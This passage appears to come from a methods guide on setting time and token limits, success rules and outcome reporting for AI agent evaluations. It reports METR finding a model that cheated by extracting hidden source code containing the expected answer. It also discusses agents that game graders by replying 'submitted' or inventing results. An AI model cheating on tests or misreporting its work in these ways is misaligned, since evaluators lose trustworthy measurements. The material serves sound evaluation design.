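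One way to choose a limit is to start from a solution that works. Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a reference solution. For tasks with too little time, memory or processing power, *Benchmarks as Software* generally raised the limit to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed. This takes little effort, and anyone can check it. The paper rejected tuning each limit to the agents' results, which would have required repeated test runs and another subjective choice.

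The main objection is that a reference solution is a finished script, so its running time doesn't include reading the task, planning or recovering from mistakes. For a 25-minute simulation, the minimum would be 37.5 minutes, ignoring the time for grading. An agent that spends 8 minutes writing the input files has 4.5 minutes left after running the simulation once, so it can't repeat the simulation if it finds an error. The rule ensures that a correct solution fits within the limit, but the agent may still not have time to find one.

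An evaluator can instead base the limit on how long agents take. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) selected 82 hard tasks from 29 benchmarks and typically set the limit at 1.2 times the running time of the fastest leading model. This limit allows time for planning and mistakes, but the evaluator has to run expensive models first, and it favours fast models. A model that needs 30% longer than the fastest would time out on every task with this limit. In the paper's tests of nine models, 31% of runs timed out without an answer.

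### Several limits, or a budget in tokens

Running a sweep over several time limits avoids having to pick one. The shorter limits add relatively little running time. If an agent uses all the time it gets, separate runs with limits of 8, 4, 2 and 1 hours take 15 hours in total, less than twice as long as the 8-hour run alone. The longest limit accounts for most of the expense, which is why Terminal-Bench ran its sweep on only some of its agents.

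Each further gain of the same size also takes more tokens. On its simulated networks, AISI found that performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. If the pattern continued, the next gain of that size would take a billion tokens.

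To decide when a budget is large enough, AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve harder tasks. On a set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI found that larger budgets helped older models only a little, while newer models kept improving. A budget that was large enough for older models may therefore be too small for newer ones.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sets both a token limit and a time limit. After the runs, it checks whether the model had enough tokens, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR allowed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit up to then, and found that tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. This is fairly good evidence that the limit was high enough.

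METR estimated the scores at smaller budgets from the same runs, by counting every run still unfinished at the smaller budget as a failure. Some models' scores jump near the end of the full budget, because the harness reminds the agent to submit its work when it has almost run out of tokens. An agent with a real budget of 5 million tokens would have received the reminder much earlier, so the method probably underestimates how well these models would do with smaller budgets.

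A token budget has the advantage that a slow provider doesn't reduce how much work an agent can do. METR doesn't report how long its agents take, because the time varies so much with the provider and the set-up. But tokens are a poor measure of slow jobs, because a simulation uses none while it runs. An agent that waits for the simulation in a single tool call uses hardly any tokens, while an agent that keeps checking on it uses tokens for every check.

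Token counts are also hard to compare between agents. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a larger token budget partly because a difference in the model's interface made the harness use more tokens per action. The total number of tokens processed grows faster than the conversation, since the harness normally resends the whole conversation with each request. If an agent adds 1,000 tokens at every step, its conversation is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has processed about 5 million tokens.

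To avoid this, an evaluator using Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, can count only the tokens that the model writes, give the tokens it reads a lower weight, or set a limit in dollars, according to the manual page *Setting Limits*. The dollar limit covers only the model's fees, so computing time on a cluster needs its own budget, such as the 100 nanoseconds of simulated time per liquid in the battery study.

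### Which minutes count

A time limit can also exclude delays that the agent did not cause. Inspect has both an ordinary time limit and a "working limit", which does not count time spent on failed requests to the model, waiting for other runs to free up the evaluator's machines, or waiting for a person's approval.

Inspect does not treat time in a cluster's queue as waiting by default. If a tool submits a job and stays open until the job finishes, all of that time counts as work unless the evaluator has marked the queueing time as waiting in the tool's code. Suppose a run consists of 6 minutes of writing and short commands, 3 minutes of failed requests, 20 minutes in the queue and 25 minutes of simulation.

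| What the clock counts | Time used |
|---|---|
| Everything | 54 minutes |
| Inspect's working time | 51 minutes |
| Inspect's working time, with the queue marked as waiting | 31 minutes |

A service test should use the first figure, because the user has to wait for the queue and the provider too. The last figure suits a capability test. It leaves out the time spent waiting for other people's jobs but includes the simulation, whose length depends partly on the agent's choices.

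The main problem with a working limit is that it can leave some of an agent's computing time uncounted. If the model provider fails for 20 minutes while a simulation runs in the background, the simulation keeps running but those 20 minutes don't count towards the limit. Inspect also checks the working limit only at certain points, such as when the agent calls the model, so a long command can overrun it. AISI therefore tells evaluators to always set an ordinary time limit as well. In its example, the working limit is 10 minutes and the ordinary limit is 30 minutes.

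### A protocol for slow simulations

The tissue-modelling study by Chandratre, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Morpheus AI*, shows how the limits for slow jobs can be combined. Each agent read a biology paper, built a model of the tissue, simulated it and submitted a single model file.

As described earlier, the agents had four hours per run and could see the remaining time. Each simulation could run for up to one hour, and agents could not start new ones in the last ten minutes. The harness also stopped any simulation still running at minute 230, so one that started at minute 200 had only 30 minutes. Agents could take any number of steps and make any number of tool calls.

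This would suit the 25-minute simulation well. An agent could run it nine times in a row, or start it as late as minute 205 and still have time to report the result.

If the infrastructure failed, for example because a provider went down or the account reached its quota, Chandratre and colleagues restarted the run with an empty workspace and the full four hours. If a run timed out, produced an invalid file or had a failed simulation, they counted it as a result and did not repeat it.

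After each run, their software simulated the final model again without the agent, rather than relying on what the agent reported. A separate language model then scored the output on three to ten criteria that the agent had never seen. A run scored zero if this simulation failed or produced nothing to score, so an agent could not earn points by replying that a job was running or by inventing a result.

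On 225 earlier runs, the scorer gave exactly the same score as human experts 62% of the time, and the average difference was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. In two of the main runs, it accepted ratios of 1,756 and 2,861, although the criterion required a value between 10 and 1,000. An ordinary program would be more reliable for numerical checks like this one.

The four-hour limit seems to have been long enough. The median run with GPT-6.1 Sol took 70 minutes, and 4 of the 225 runs timed out. Even if a longer limit had turned those 4 from complete failures into perfect results, the average score would have risen by less than 0.02. This assumes that the agents in the other runs would have worked the same way with a later deadline.

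The one-hour cap on simulations affected at least one result. A model of a worm's developing germ cells stopped at about 53 hours after hatching, but the task required 87.5. The cap could also have led agents to choose simpler models that would finish in time, and the number of timeouts would not reflect this.

Model fees averaged $3.74 per run for GPT-6.1 Sol when the agent could run simulations. The time limits suit simulations that take minutes, and an evaluator with longer simulations would have to scale them up. At the same ratio, six-hour simulations would need a 24-hour run.

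### Testing the success rule first

An evaluator can test a success rule before running any real agent, using trivial agents that need no model. Suppose a test has 20 tasks. In 16 of them, the agent must run a simulation and report a number. In two, it lacks a necessary tool and should say so. In the other two, it must watch a colleague's job and report when the job finishes, but the job doesn't finish during the run, so the agent should keep waiting. The table compares the response rule with a rule that checks for the right result on each task.

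| Agent | Passes under the response rule | Passes under the task-specific rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Always replies "submitted" | 20 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 2 |
| Always does the right thing | 16 | 20 |

Under the response rule, an agent that always replies "submitted" scores higher than the perfect agent. The perfect agent loses two points because the grader counts its honest report about the missing tool as a refusal, and two more because it sends no message while it waits.

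The second rule is much better, but it still gives two points each to the agents that do nothing or refuse everything. An evaluator can remove these points by pairing the tasks. Each task with a missing tool would also appear in the test with the tool available, and the agent would get credit only if it handled both versions correctly. Cheng and colleagues' method of removing tools from solvable tasks would produce such pairs automatically. Each job that never finishes should likewise be paired with one that does. None of the three trivial agents could then score any points.

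The evaluator should also test the grader on answers known to be right and answers known to be wrong. If a correct answer fails, the grader is too strict or the task doesn't work. When Shi and colleagues reviewed their candidate tasks, they found four in which the software never triggered the events the grader was waiting for, so every run timed out whatever the agent did. A reference solution would have timed out too.

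Only wrong answers can show that a grader accepts everything, because such a grader also accepts the right ones. On one Terminal-Bench task, a faulty environment left the grader without the correct output to compare against, so it accepted wrong outputs. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53% to 37%. For the copper calculation, the seven scripts that ran normally but gave the wrong energy would make good test cases.

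### Reporting the outcomes

The success rule must also cover runs in which the agent cheats, and how those runs are scored can matter more than any other setting. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, in three ways from the same runs.

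| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success had raised the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. The way a success rule treats cheating can therefore affect one model's result much more than another's.

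Readers can account for such choices if the evaluator reports how many runs ended in each way. The table below gives these counts for the 120 catalysis requests, with each run in exactly one row.

| Outcome | Which runs belong here | Catalysis requests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The agent gave a result that passed an independent check, or rightly declined | unknown |
| Wrong | The agent gave a result that failed the check, or cheated | unknown, but the researchers noticed two hallucinations |
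| Refused | The agent declined a task that it could have done | 0, but the paper does not explain how it identified refusals |
| Acknowledged but unfinished | The agent replied without a result, for example that a job was running, or asked a question | unknown |
| Timed out | The harness stopped the run at the limit | 3 |
| Infrastructure failure | The equipment or a provider spoiled the run | none reported |

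The published 97.5% combines the rows for correct, wrong and unfinished runs, and possibly some infrastructure failures in which the agent passed on an error message, so the correct rate could be anything up to 97.5%. An expert could find the correct rate by checking all 117 responses, which would take about ten hours at five minutes each. Checking a random sample of 30 would take two and a half hours but give a less precise estimate. If 24 of the 30 were correct, the correct rate among all the responses would probably be between about 60% and 90%.

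A run can belong to two of these categories if the agent has already saved a wrong result when the harness stops it. Shi and colleagues divided failures on Harbor-Index into 453 timeouts with no answer, 361 near misses and 445 answers that were far off. The first group excludes timed-out runs that left an answer. The three groups total 1,259, but the pass rates imply 1,333 failures, so 74 are in none of them. Some of these may be timed-out runs with wrong answers.

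To avoid this ambiguity, the evaluator should record separately how each run ended and what result it left, if any. In the table, every run that the harness stopped at the limit goes under "timed out", with a note on what it left. For the earlier example of 100 runs, the entry might be "20 timed out, of which 2 left a correct result, 8 a wrong one and 10 nothing". Readers could then calculate the score under whichever counting rule they prefer. The "acknowledged but unfinished" category needs a similar note if the evaluator later checks the jobs and finds that some produced a correct result.

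Outcomes are hard to interpret without knowing the conditions the agents worked under. A report should state at least the limits, the hardware, the harness and the number of runs behind each percentage.

| Setting | Tissue-modelling study, GPT-6.1 Sol | Catalysis requests |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | 4 hours per run, 60 minutes per simulation, remaining time visible | 10 minutes per run |
| Hardware | missing from the paper's methods | cloud batch system for heavy computations |
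| Harness | Codex, version 0.160.0 | a supervisor with six sub-agents |
| Denominator | 225 runs: 15 studies, 5 sets of tools, 3 runs each; infrastructure failures rerun | 120 runs, one per request; timeouts count as failures |

The tissue-modelling study does not report its hardware, which matters because a faster processor would get further in the 60 minutes allowed for each simulation. If the study were repeated on slower machines, the cap might interrupt many more simulations, even with the same agent and limits.
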